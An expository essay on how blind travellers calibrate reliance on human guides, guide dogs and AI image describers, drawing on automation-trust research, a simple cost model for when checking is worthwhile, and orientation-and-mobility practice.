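# Relying on a guide that makes mistakes: what blind travellers' experience with human guides and guide dogs suggests about trust in assistive AI

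## Guides, trust and calibrated reliance: the basic ideas

Blind and low-vision people often travel, read and identify things with the help of a guide. The guide may be a sighted person who offers an arm, a trained dog in harness, a volunteer on a video call or, more recently, an AI system that describes aloud what a camera picks up. All of these guides make mistakes, and the person who depends on them often can't see the mistake directly. So, many times a day, that person has to decide whether to act on the guide's word or movement or check it first, and how to check.

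Engineers have long worried about how people in cockpits and on ships' bridges decide when to rely on a machine, because people tend to stop checking a system that is usually right. AI now presents nearly everybody with the same decision. Blind travellers have older and wider experience of it, with people and animals as well as machines, and have developed their own methods and disagreements. It is unclear how much of that experience applies to AI, because a friend, a dog and a language model make different kinds of mistakes.

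### The aids

Instructors divide getting around into orientation and mobility. Orientation is knowing where one is, which way one is facing and how to reach the destination. Mobility is moving safely through the space immediately ahead. APH ConnectCenter's *What is Orientation and Mobility?* defines the terms similarly but includes crossing streets and using buses and trains in mobility. Western Michigan University's *Orientation and Mobility for Working-Age Adults* puts more weight on how a person mentally organises a place as part of orientation. A person can be good at one and bad at the other, for example by walking safely in the wrong direction.

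Neither skill needs sight. For example, the US federal definition of these services for children, reproduced in the Colorado Department of Education's *Orientation and Mobility (O&M) Services*, includes using sound at a traffic light to cross the street. Specialists also teach landmarks, compass directions, what to do when lost and, on APH ConnectCenter's list, how to ask for or decline assistance, including help from a guide.

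The long cane, or white cane, is the simplest aid. It differs from a support cane, which bears weight and is too short to probe with. The traveller moves the long cane ahead along the ground and feels obstacles, steps and changes of surface through the hand. This information is immediate and hard to misinterpret, but it covers only the ground, so an overhanging sign or barrier can still hit the traveller in the face.

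A human guide, also called a sighted guide, leads the traveller, usually by offering an arm. A guide dog steers around obstacles and finds the open path, but it cannot read street signs, so its handler, the blind or low-vision person who works with it, has to know the way. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 108 studies, cites one large school's figure of about US$60,000 to breed, raise and train a single dog, a cost the school covers.

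Zandi and colleagues ask why blind people still rely on canes and guide dogs after decades of electronic alternatives. One reason they give is that many electronic aids emit a stream of tones and warnings, which compete with the traffic noise and echoes that blind travellers use to keep track of what the camera misses. Another is that engineers often built these aids without involving the people who would use them. In an earlier review that Zandi and colleagues draw on, only 39% of projects had involved blind or low-vision people in the first design phase, and none of 75 systems had got past the middle stages of development.

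Still, neither a cane nor a dog can name a building, read a notice or tell one tin from another. Blind people have always asked sighted people for that help, and phones have made it easier to find. Be My Eyes, a free service that began in 2015, connects blind callers by live video to volunteers, who might read out a label or help with an unfamiliar place. In March, the company reported more than a million blind or low-vision users and over ten million volunteers (Be My Eyes, 2026). Aira offers a similar service with trained professional interpreters, available at any hour, and sells most of their time by the minute. On a podcast from Hadley, a blind user, Everette Bacon, recalled using an Aira interpreter to go through the settings of a CPAP machine (a breathing device for sleep) whose only output was a digital screen.

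AI describers take over part of this work. Microsoft released Seeing AI in 2017. By the time the app reached Android phones, it could read short text and whole documents, recognise banknotes, describe scenes and scan product barcodes, with beeps to help the user aim (Microsoft, *Seeing AI App Launches on Android*). In March 2023, Be My Eyes added Be My AI, which answers questions about pictures the user sends. General chatbots now do the same job. Google's Gemini Live, for example, has a mode for blind and low-vision users (Digital Matters, *Guided Vision in Gemini Live*, 2026). Users can also now wear the camera instead of holding it. Veterans with visual impairments in Pittsburgh have been learning to use AI smart glasses, and the pressing question for Charlie Haley, 87, was about reading (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, *Pittsburgh veterans with visual impairments offered a measure of independence*,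 2026).

A describer of this kind supplies only words, whereas a cane or a dog gives physical cues through the hand. A false description does no harm until the user acts on it, so the user has a moment to doubt it if there is any reason to.

### Trust and reliance

The basic terms come from engineering. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley wrote about aircraft and other automated systems, using "misuse" for relying on automation too much and "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped. The plainer names are over-reliance and under-reliance. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people left working with it.

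In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust from reliance, which are often confused in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. The distinction matters for blind users because their circumstances often determine whether they rely on a guide.

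Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of over-reliance. Its crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of under-reliance comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

They also distinguish three grounds for trust: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its makers built it to do). Trust based only on a guide's performance is fragile, since one bad day can undo it.

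Philosophers mean something narrower by "trust". Annette Baier argued in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) that trusting people means depending on their good will, whereas relying on them may only mean depending on their habits, fears or desire for profit. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to set their clocks. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Trust, by contrast, "can be betrayed, or at least let down". Later writers often mention only betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects to this, with some justice, because people are let down more often than they are betrayed. For example, a human guide who forgets to mention a step lets the traveller down but does not betray them.

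Critics of Baier's account point out that people trust strangers without presuming much good will, and that a confidence trickster counts on the victim's good will without trusting the victim, so good will seems neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* covers these objections and several attempts to revise the account. Most versions still hold that an alarm clock can disappoint its owner but not betray them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Karen Jones allowed that one can trust "artificial" agents, but the entry's examples are firms and government bodies. On that view, a user whose app misreads a label has no grievance against the app, but may have one against the company that sold it as dependable.

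Both senses of trust are useful, but confusing them causes trouble because they treat checking differently. In the engineers' sense, one can trust a phone app, a dog or a person, and checking is a sensible way of using any of them. In the philosophers' sense, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the more one monitors a person, the less one is trusting them. That is why "are you sure?" can hurt a human guide but does no harm when typed to a machine. The engineers' sense allows a comparison between people, dogs and AI because it does not require anyone to credit software with good will.

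### Right on average, wrong case by case

Calibration is the match between trust and what the guide can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the guide's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also add two refinements that are more useful than the main term. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's ability. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or just to the system as a whole. Someone whose trust is highly specific might believe an AI describer about large print on a box in daylight but doubt it about an oven dial in a dim kitchen.

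In an invented example, an AI describer gives 100 answers, and 90 are right. Two users, Ana and Ben, each act on 90 of the 100, so their overall rate of reliance matches its accuracy. Ana has learnt where it fails and rejects the ten wrong answers, while Ben rejects ten at random. The table gives Ben's expected results.

| | User acts on the answer | User does not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer right (90)** | Useful help: Ana 90, Ben 81 | Help wasted: Ana 0, Ben 9 |
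| **Answer wrong (10)** | Error acted on: Ana 0, Ben 9 | Error avoided: Ana 10, Ben 1 |

Ben trusts the system about the right amount overall, but he has no way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If he simply trusted it less, he would reject more good answers and still accept most of the bad ones. Calibrated reliance means following the guide where it tends to be right, and checking or refusing where it tends to be wrong.

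Over-reliance means following a guide more than its record in that kind of case warrants. A single accident can't establish that, so an error acted on (the bottom left cell) is not necessarily over-reliance. If a guide is right 999 times in 1,000 at some task, following it is sensible, and the person it misleads the one time it is wrong has had bad luck.

We can learn little about any of this from general ratings of trust, so Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) measured calibration case by case in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed each of 418 people in the UK fifteen AI assessments of skin lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had influenced the result. After each assessment, participants rated their trust and estimated how good the prediction was, and the researchers compared these judgments with the AI's real performance.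 Calibration did not improve with practice, although the researchers had expected it to. Of the introductions they tried, only one that disclosed a limitation (that slightly rotating or blurring a photograph could change the prediction a lot) reliably affected case-by-case calibration.

The participants had only fifteen cases to learn from, and no action depended on their ratings. Practice also might not have helped because they did not learn the true diagnoses. People learn little from experience when they don't find out which answers were wrong, and blind users of AI describers often don't find out.

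People who readily trust automation can be better at catching its failures. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a "complacency" scale to measure people's general readiness to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See call the result unexpected and suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust. That explanation is a guess, but the result counts against the idea that general suspicion keeps people safe.

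### When a check is worth making

Checking takes effort, and nobody checks everything. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the guide is wrong in a given kind of case, *L* the loss if the user acts on an error, *c* the burden of making a check, and *d* the detectability, meaning the chance that the check exposes the error in time. *L* and *c* can be measured in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

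Someone who relies without checking loses, on average,

*pL*.

Someone who checks pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that slip through, which are a share 1 − *d* of them all:

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*.

The second figure is smaller than the first only when

*pdL* > *c*.

So even when the stakes are high, a check is worthwhile only if it can find the error. The other option is to ask a person. If asking takes *h* in time, money and bother, and the person is wrong with probability *q*, the average loss is *h* + *qL*.

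In this made-up example, *p* = 0.05, *c* = 1, *d* = 0.1, *h* = 10 and *q* = 0.01. A check this poor might be asking the same app about the same blurry photograph again, which will quite possibly produce the same mistake. *L* is 1 for a can of drink, where an error means the wrong flavour, and 1,000 for a bottle of medicine.

| | Simply rely | Check | Ask a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drink can, *d* = 0.1 | **0.05** | 1.045 | 10.01 |
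| Medicine, *d* = 0.1 | 50 | 46 | **20** |
| Medicine with barcode check, *d* = 0.8 | 50 | **11** | 20 |

For the can, relying is the best choice by a wide margin, so a user who never checks cans is acting reasonably. For the medicine, the weak check lowers the total only from 50 to 46, and asking a person is best. With these numbers, the weak check is the best choice only when *L* is between 200 and about 257. Below that range relying is best, and above it asking a person is.

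The only change in the bottom row is that the check is a barcode scan. Scanning a barcode doesn't depend on interpreting a picture of the label, so the two methods are less likely to fail together. Checking breaks even with the human when *d* is 0.62, and beats the human if the scan raises *d* to 0.8. Seeing AI includes a barcode scanner of this kind, but it has limits that the calculation leaves out. For example, a product code won't reveal that somebody has put the wrong tablets back in the box.

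The rule leaves out what happens after a check exposes an error. The check does not supply the right answer, so the user may still have to call someone. In the barcode example this adds about 0.8 to the 11, which does not change the ranking. The rule also leaves out false alarms, which are a bigger omission. Suppose the check catches 80% of errors but also flags 10% of correct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it then flags 40 that are wrong and 95 that are right. A user who finds that most warnings are groundless will start to ignore them, which is the route to disuse that Parasuraman and Riley describe.

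*c* and *h* also include more than money. Listening takes time, and Mirchandani's *AI can describe a picture* (2026) reports a University of Maryland study which found that Be My AI often gives long answers instead of the one detail the user wants. Asking a person means showing a stranger one's kitchen or prescription. Be My Eyes has had to respond to volunteers who posted videos of their calls, though its *Respect, Trust, and Scale* (2026) puts such cases at under 0.002% of calls. Services can also lower *h*. Aira Verify, a free feature described in Aira's *In Case You Missed It*, sends the picture and the AI's answer to a human interpreter, who judges whether the answer is accurate.

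These calculations help identify why people rely on an aid too much or too little, even though nobody does them at the medicine cabinet. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists among the causes failing to notice that there is an alternative and misjudging what each alternative is worth. A user who has never heard of the barcode scanner has the first problem. A user who thinks *p* is 0.001 when it is 0.05 has the second, and teaching them about barcode scanners will not correct it.

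### Compelled reliance

If *d* is zero, the condition *pdL* > *c* fails however large *L* becomes, because a check that cannot find an error is never worth making. The choice then depends on whether there is a person to ask. At three in the morning, or with a private letter, *h* might rise from 10 to 60. The total for asking about the medicine would then be 70, against 50 for relying, so the option with the lowest total is to follow a guide one has good reason to doubt. Sometimes one can also leave the bottle alone until morning, but waiting may do harm if the dose matters.

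Elavsky and Bearfield (2025), in *Playing telephone with generative models*, use the term "compelled reliance" for situations where the user has no reasonable alternative to accepting the model's output. They write about charts, where a blind analyst who asks a model to describe a graph cannot look at the graph to check the description. They point out that consistently distrusting a mostly correct system leads to worse results overall than consistently trusting it, so accepting its output is reasonable, and the danger is in the minority of cases where the model is wrong and the user has no sign of the error.

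To show what such errors look like, Elavsky and Bearfield had models play the children's game of telephone. A model described a chart of money lost to various kinds of theft, a fresh instance drew a chart from the description, another described the new chart, and so on. In one run of Claude Sonnet 4, the values 5.3, 4.1, 3.8 and 0.34 (billions of dollars) became 5.5, 4.5, 4 and 0.5 by the end. In a run of GPT-4o, "more than 19" became 19.1. When asked for a version for a blind reader, both models credited the data to an "Economic Policy Foundation" instead of the Economic Policy Institute. This was one chart and two models, and they present it as a provocation, not as a measurement of how often models err. It does illustrate low detectability, because all of the false statements sound plausible.

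They locate the fault outside the user. Under the social model of disability, barriers in people's surroundings disable them, and a system that gives users no way to test its output creates what they call a "verification disability", which can also affect a sighted person at the end of an automated pipeline. They suggest mostly old remedies: a table of the underlying data, a rendering in sound, the original author's own description, or a friend or colleague. In the terms of the rule, the first three raise *d*, while asking a friend or colleague incurs *h*. If an organisation drops its human-written descriptions and leaves blind readers with a model's, the closest of Parasuraman and Riley's terms is "abuse", since the reader has not misused anything.

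Long before there were AI describers, Baier wrote that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." In her example, people may have no choice but to keep shopping at the local shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves.

Someone who at first relies on a guide only because they have to may, however, come to believe its answers after a year in which they seem good. With *p* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.1, a user gets a wrong answer once in 20 times but notices one only once in 200, so the guide appears to make a tenth as many errors as it does.

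This makes behaviour hard to interpret. A blind person who follows a false description may trust the system too much, or may have weighed the options correctly and had no better one. Counting how often people act on errors cannot distinguish these cases. Offering people an easy check that works would be a better test, because someone who relied on the system only because they had no alternative will probably use the check, while someone who over-trusts the system will see no need for it.

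## Human guides: what a traveller hands over and what can be asked back

When no other check works, travellers usually ask a person. Human guides also make mistakes, but the traveller can notice and respond to many of them, partly because of how the two walk together.

### Walking with a guide

People often learn to walk with a human guide before they take up a cane or a dog, according to OIB-TAC (2023), a US centre that supports services for older blind people. The centre prefers "human guide" to "sighted guide" because a blind person can guide too. Merry-Noel Chamberlain, a travel instructor in Nebraska, gives an example in *Sighted/Human Guide* (2015). A blind man at a crossing asked the nearest pedestrian for help and took the pedestrian's arm. He heard the pedestrian's own long cane only when they set off, and they both got across safely.

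According to *Step-by-Step* (2022), from the Canadian charity CNIB, the guide asks whether the person wants help and, if so, touches the back of their hand. The traveller then takes the guide's arm just above the elbow, with the fingers on the inside and the thumb on the outside, and walks beside the guide, half a step behind. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (2024) puts the traveller a full step behind. Helen Keller Services' *Human Guide Techniques* explains that the guide's arm hangs loose, which lets the traveller feel small changes in movement and direction.

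The guide walks half a step ahead, so the guide reaches every obstacle first and the traveller feels the guide's movements. But at a normal walking pace, half a step takes only about a quarter of a second, which is hardly enough time to react, so the manuals also tell guides to pause and speak. The guide approaches stairs or a kerb squarely, stops, and says whether the step goes up or down. The traveller finds the edge with a cane or foot, and the guide goes first and stays one step ahead. At a narrow gap, the guide moves the guiding arm behind their back, and the traveller straightens their own arm and steps in behind so they walk in single file. At a door, the traveller needs to know which side it opens on and whether it opens towards them or away, and moves to the hinge side to hold it. When they part, the guide should say so and leave the traveller next to something solid, such as a wall.

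CNIB tells guides never to take the traveller's arm or push them along, because this is rude and works less well. Chamberlain gives a better reason: a traveller who holds the guide's elbow can let go at any moment. If the guide holds the traveller's elbow, the traveller can't easily get away and may not be able to use a cane. Chamberlain advises the traveller to take the guide's hand off politely, move into the proper position and explain that it is easier to follow this way. The Hines Break is a set manoeuvre for this. A glossary from the Colorado Department of Education defines it as a method of disengaging "unwanted or incorrect" guiding, and one mobility curriculum, *Outline of O&M Skills/Concepts*, lists it right after getting help from the public.

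### What the traveller keeps doing

A traveller who takes a guide's arm hands over most of the work of mobility: finding a clear path, judging gaps and spotting steps. The traveller also tends to hand over orientation, unless they make an effort to keep track of where they are. Chamberlain wants people to keep using the cane as if they were alone, since it may find something the guide has missed. Chamberlain also wants them to build a mental map by noting turns, slopes, echoes and traffic, and by asking the names of the streets they cross. Somebody who stops paying attention, perhaps because of a good conversation, may end up somewhere unfamiliar and not know how to get back.

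Chamberlain describes a lesson for students who depend on guides too much. The instructor leads the student to a café, distracting them with chat and questions, and for advanced students adds a wrong turn or two. Over refreshments they discuss the route. Then they go back to the start, and the student has to find the café alone. The student usually discovers landmarks they missed the first time, and so learns how little of the first walk they took in. They repeat the walk three or four times, and it gets faster. This is a teacher's account, not an experiment.

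Vincenzi, Taylor and Stumpf (2021), in *Interdependence in Action*, recorded how experienced pairs divide the work. Four blind or partially sighted people and their regular guides wore body cameras on everyday journeys, and the researchers analysed 40 short segments from about four hours of video. In one, Luke was holding his friend Alice's arm and talking about the weather. Alice broke in with "step down Luke", at a higher pitch, just as his cane touched the pavement, and he didn't hesitate. If Alice had forgotten to mention the kerb, he would probably have found it with his cane anyway.

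The other pairs needed even fewer words. Sara said "go skinny" to her husband, George, and put her arm behind her back. When pedestrians approached Nick and Alan, Nick gave no spoken warning but slowed down, stopped talking and veered to the right, and Alan went quiet and followed. A stranger guiding a traveller would not know how to use these signals, and the traveller would not know what the stranger's silence meant.

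### How human guides go wrong

According to Chamberlain, a stranger may walk the traveller into a door frame, forget to mention a step or leave them in the wrong place. Holding the guide's arm helps with some of these errors more than others. If the guide forgets to announce a step down, the traveller still feels the guide's body drop. But if the guide misjudges a gap, their movements give no warning, because they may pass through comfortably while the traveller, who is further out to the side, hits the frame.

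Other errors come from leaving something out. Blokland, van Loef and colleagues (2025), in *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, interviewed eleven Dutch people with visual impairments. One recalled a station assistant who announced "some steps" without saying whether they went up or down, though steps down are riskier. Another described a passer-by who suddenly grabbed them and took them across a road. The crossing may have been safe, but it left them with no idea where they were.

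Directions from sighted people can be hard to follow. Sighted people often describe a space as "U-shaped" or "H-shaped", and blind interviewees in *I Want to Figure Things Out* (2022) had trouble with such descriptions and had to ask for clarification. Barbara Pierce, a blind traveller, recounts two encounters in *We Don't Have North here*. When she asked a man in an airport the way to the escalator, he replied at once, "Thirty feet ahead at two o'clock." She guessed correctly that he was a pilot. In a hotel lobby, she asked an employee which way was north. The woman paused and said, "We don't have north here," so Pierce asked someone else. The employee's answer was so plainly useless that it only wasted some time, but a brisk "left" from someone who had confused left and right would have been worse.

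Guides also leave without making it clear they are going. Vincenzi and colleagues filmed Nick telling Alan to "wait here" and going back into a café for a forgotten backpack. Alan asked him a question and got no answer. In a shop, Sara murmured that she was putting some socks back, and George kept talking to her after she had walked off.

Travellers sometimes make mistakes themselves by relying too little on a guide. APH ConnectCenter's *Traveling and Orienting Outdoors* warns that people who have lost part of their sight may keep trusting their eyes when touch and movement are more accurate, including when they are walking with a guide. Such under-reliance can cause a stumble as easily as a careless guide can.

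### Checking a person

Pierce could judge the pilot's answer by its form, since it is hard to give a distance and a clock direction without knowing where the escalator is. A traveller holding a guide's arm can judge the guide from the first few steps and doorways. Chamberlain advises being especially alert with cab drivers, shop clerks and other short-term guides, and telling them what works. Most are members of the public who mainly want to avoid walking the traveller into things, so the traveller may have to train them on the spot.

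Some people prefer spoken directions to being led. *Finding Places, and Getting Assistance or Not*, a post to a National Federation of the Blind mailing list, describes asking strangers, "Is this the right way to the restroom?" If it isn't, the writer asks for directions but declines to be led, and listens and feels for what is nearby on the way. A stranger who doesn't know may say yes to be helpful, so "Which way is the restroom?" is a better test if the traveller already has a guess and doesn't reveal it.

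Travellers can also use their surroundings to detect a wrong direction. One of Blokland and colleagues' interviewees knew a route partly by the sound of an overhang, and not hearing it meant a wrong turn. If a stranger's directions include something the traveller can hear or touch, rather than just "over there", the traveller will find out fairly soon whether the directions were right.

A person can also explain the same thing another way. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (2026) analyses a Be My Eyes video call in which the volunteer, Morgan, could not easily tell the blind caller, Laura, where to move an object. Morgan had Laura touch the camera and then put her hand back on the object. Both then knew where the camera was in relation to Laura's hand, and Morgan could refer to a fixed point when giving instructions.

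A guide's hesitation is also useful to the traveller. The hotel employee's pause was a warning, and a guide who slows down may be unsure of the ground. But CNIB tells guides to use "a calm, even tone" to show that they are confident and in control. That may reassure a nervous traveller, but a guide who sounds confident while feeling lost hides one of the traveller's best clues. It would be better for the guide to say calmly that they aren't sure.

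Finally, the traveller can hold a person responsible. A friend who forgets a step will probably apologise and take more care at the next one. This works less well with strangers, who have usually gone by the time the traveller notices the mistake. People also disagree about who is responsible. Chamberlain thinks that a traveller who holds the guide's arm takes responsibility for their own safety and relieves the guide of it. Bystanders often assume that the guide is responsible. Booker, an interviewee in *I Want to Figure Things Out*, said that people take Booker's sister for a caretaker and disapprove whenever she seems not to be doing her job.

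No study appears to measure how well blind travellers' trust in human guides matches the guides' reliability. The nearest is *Identification of Haptic Based Guiding Using Hard Reins*, in which one volunteer used a stiff 70-centimetre rein to lead another, who was blindfolded and could not hear, along a winding path. The researchers modelled the follower's trust as a damped inertial system, roughly a mass whose resistance to the guide's pull changes over time. This may capture how readily a person follows, but not whether the guide deserved that trust, and the volunteers were not blind. In the second part of *Wayfinding with Impaired Vision*, mobility instructors described trust in oneself, in one's other senses and in the instructor as a foundation of training, but interviews can't show how well that trust matches anyone's accuracy. The methods in this section therefore rest on experience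 and common sense, and although they are plausible, nobody knows how many errors they catch.

### What help costs

The people Blokland and colleagues interviewed most often praised human help for being faster than travelling alone. It also saves energy, which one interviewee preferred to spend on a theatre group. As drawbacks, they mentioned feeling like a burden, worrying about seeming helpless, the price of some services, and finding nobody around when they needed help.

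The feeling of being a burden grows with repeated requests. *Because Some Sighted People, They Don't Know What the Heck You're Talking* (2023), a study of blind people on TikTok, found that people are more willing to ask for help when they have many possible helpers, because going back to the same few feels like bothering them. They also prefer to ask friends they have helped. One of the Dutch interviewees chooses outings that the companion will enjoy too, so as not to treat them as a driver. Another avoids asking for help in a hospital waiting room by starting a conversation with whoever has just found the ticket machine, learning where it is and what number that person has, and then listening for them to leave.

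Accepting help can also mean giving up privacy and control. Kenneth Jernigan, a former president of the National Federation of the Blind, pointed out in *The Nature of Independence*, a 1993 speech, that a person may want to visit a girlfriend or buy a present without a companion. A cane or a dog allows that. Five interviewees in *I Want to Figure Things Out* found it difficult to supervise the people helping them, which mattered to their sense of independence.

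Some DeafBlind people want more human help. A DeafBlind writer in The Montreal Review's *Co Navigation* complains that US policymakers would rather pay for technology or guide dogs than for human support providers. Some DeafBlind people move to another state because it offers more support providers.

### Passivity or interdependence

Jernigan gave the speech in reply to teenage students at the Louisiana Center for the Blind. They wrote to him in 1992 to ask why he had walked on a sighted person's arm at the Federation's convention and on a visit to their centre. One explained that their teachers would "fuss" at them for doing that, because students who did it too much might come to prefer it to the cane.

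Jernigan answered that he had taught travel instructors and had once visited fourteen states alone in eleven days. He took an arm because it made conversation easier and got him through a crowd faster. The US education secretary, who was sighted, had come to the same convention with an assistant who drove him, walked him in and met him as he left the platform, and nobody thought him dependent. To Jernigan, independence "means choices and the power to make those choices stick." But he conceded that he would behave differently if he were a student, and he warned against people who plead convenience to hide that they can't manage alone. An observer who sees someone take an arm can't tell whether that person could manage without it.

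Chamberlain worries more about the second kind. When instructors guide a student to the car and back before and after every cane lesson, they teach that the cane isn't practical. Some of these students later seldom go anywhere alone, and build "a brick wall" around themselves with a guide as the only way out. But Chamberlain also thinks that the best independent travellers use a guide now and then, and that refusing one on principle can be dangerous.

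In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018), Bennett, Brady and Branham argued that the field's traditional focus on independence needs a complement that shows how people create access together and how much disabled people contribute to it. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) breaks their frame into four points: it focuses on relations rather than individual capabilities, recognises that several kinds of help happen at once, makes disabled people's work visible and challenges the ranking of some abilities above others. Bennett and colleagues offer the frame as one possible orientation rather than a prescription, so adopting it does not require anyone to stop learning to use a cane.

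Vincenzi and colleagues applied the idea to guiding. When Alice let go of Luke in a café, he froze. Luke lives alone and regularly travels by himself, though freezing could have made him seem helpless. They suggest that by stopping he avoided collisions and invited Alice to offer her arm again. This is an interpretation of a video, and they acknowledge that participants may have experienced events differently. They also found that once a pair lost contact, the guide could act while the blind partner could mostly only react. This partly supports the opposing view, since a traveller with good orientation has more options at that moment.

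Much of this dispute is about two questions. The first is whether there is anything wrong with relying on other people, a question of values to which Jernigan and Bennett and colleagues give compatible answers. The second is whether habitual guiding weakens a person's skills, a factual question on which there is little evidence. In *How path integration abilities of blind people change in different exploration conditions*, blind participants learned straight and triangular paths better with guidance than without it, which counts against the idea that people learn nothing while being guided. But the task was harder without guidance, because participants had to find their way by sound and remember more, and the experiment did not test the effects of years of inattention.

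Teachers still have to decide whether to teach guide technique or the cane first. OIB-TAC describes guide technique as something people often learn before the cane, whereas Chamberlain would teach the cane first and guide technique when an occasion comes up. A fair test would train similar groups of beginners in each order and compare how many in each group still go out a year later when no guide is available.

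## How guide dog teams divide the work

A human guide can take over a whole journey, including the route, while a guide dog does much of the mobility work and leaves orientation to the handler. The handler plans the route, keeps track of where the team is, gives directions and decides when to cross a road. The dog walks in a straight line, steers around obstacles, stops at kerbs and steps, and may refuse a command that would put the team in danger.

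Sighted people often think the dog does much more than this. Better Health Channel, an Australian government health site, cites a British study in which 92% of people believed that the dog decides when to cross the road. In a poll of 2,000 adults reported by the UK charity Guide Dogs, 24% thought that guide dogs memorise whole towns and can lead their owners anywhere without directions. The charity's figures for those who thought that guide dogs can read traffic lights range from 21% to almost a third. In Guiding Eyes for the Blind's *Misconceptions about guide dogs*, a handler explains that the dog doesn't know when to cross, so the handler listens for the surge of traffic and tells the dog when to go.

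The belief that the dog knows the way is closer to the truth, because dogs do learn routes they walk often. *Guide dogs' navigation after a single journey* (Gaunet and Besse, 2019) reports a test of how much 23 working guide dogs in France learnt from a single trip. An instructor led each dog once along an unfamiliar residential route. Seven minutes later the instructor put on a blindfold and told the dog to find a van, which the dog had learnt to treat as the goal. Each dog did four such tasks, on different routes.

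| Task | Length of first walk | Dogs that succeeded (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the route | 298 m | 7 |
| Return to the start | 382 m | 10 |
| Take a shortcut | 258 m | 18 |
| Get round a barrier | 172 m | 16 |

The last two figures rise to 19 and 20 if we exclude mistakes the dogs made before reaching the shortcut or the barrier. The dogs may not be better at shortcuts than at repeating a route, though, because those two routes were also shorter. Instructors estimate that a team needs at least three or four trips to become familiar with a route of 300 to 400 metres, so the handler has to know the way on a new route.

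### What the handler feels

The handler holds a stiff handle attached to the dog's harness and feels the dog's pull, changes of pace and sideways moves through it. This works only if the dog pulls steadily and the handler stays slightly behind, in what schools call the following position. People differ in how much pull they need and how fast they like to walk, so instructors take students on a "Juno walk" before matching them with dogs. The instructor plays the dog and guides the student with the harness, as described in *Stage 3* (2024), a booklet from The Seeing Eye, a school in New Jersey.

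A stop is harder to interpret than a move to the side. A dog may stop for a kerb, a barrier, a car or an interesting smell, and the handler has to find out which. The *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on barricades from Guide Dogs for the Blind, a US school, says that when something blocks the whole path, the dog should lead the handler up to it so that the handler can touch and identify it. The dog should generally not make a right-angled turn there without a command, because the handler could then end up walking down a different street without realising.

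The handler and the dog often hand control back and forth. In *Co-operative interactions between blind persons and their dogs*, Naderi, Miklósi and colleagues (2001) observed British and Hungarian handlers on half-hour walks near their homes, and then teams on an obstacle course. Dogs were more likely than handlers to start a move around an obstacle or a step up, but neither partner usually started many actions in a row.

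A cane user finds a lamp post by hitting it, and can then use it as a landmark. A dog steers around the post, and the handler may never know it was there. Instructors interviewed by Blokland and colleagues pointed out that handlers still have to work out where they are and when to turn, but get fewer cues than a cane would give and have less time to use them. *Canes, Canines, and Choice*, by Silverman, Amorosino and colleagues, drew on interviews and focus groups with 31 guide dog users and nine cane users. Some handlers like having less to interpret by touch, and one said this makes travel with a dog faster and smoother. But some handlers in the study learn a new route with a cane before they take the dog along it. One used both together in heavy snow, on the advice of the dog's school, because the cane could measure the height of the snow banks.

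The gain in speed has some experimental support. Clark-Carter's doctoral thesis, *Factors affecting blind mobility* (1985), proposed measuring travel efficiency by comparing people's actual walking speed with their preferred speed. Blind pedestrians walked at or close to their preferred speed with a guide dog, and aids that gave them more warning of what lay ahead had a similar effect. Walking speed is little evidence of safety, however, because a person can walk quickly and still step into the road. *The Guide Dog as a mobility aid Part 1* (2008) covered travel performance more broadly, but it relied on 50 people to judge from memory how well they had travelled before and after getting a dog. Errors of memory and affection for the dog could both have affected their answers.

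### One street crossing

At a junction with traffic lights, a handler following the procedure in Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on street crossings starts work before reaching the kerb. As the dog slows down, the handler makes sure that they approach the kerb straight on. When the dog stops, the handler finds the edge with one foot and leaves the foot there, pointing across the road. Many kerbs are rounded and can point a person the wrong way, so the handler also checks their direction by the sound of the traffic.

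The handler then listens to the parallel traffic, which runs beside them, not across their path. When it surges forward, the lights have probably changed and the cars in front of the team have probably stopped. If the team arrives partway through a green light, the handler waits for the next surge. Some junctions are harder to judge. Cars in a turning lane may have their own signal, and where sensors in the road control the lights, a single car may trigger only seven seconds of crossing time. The school tells handlers not to cross when they hear a siren or when other noise masks the traffic. It also tells them not to set off just because other pedestrians do, since they may be jaywalking.

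Once satisfied, the handler says "forward" and waits for the dog to move. If the way is clear, the dog steps into the road and the handler follows at its pace, but the dog may refuse to move if a car is turning across their path. In the middle of the road, it may stop, back up or speed up to avoid a car, all of which Guide Dogs for the Blind considers appropriate. The handler has to go with the dog before working out the reason.

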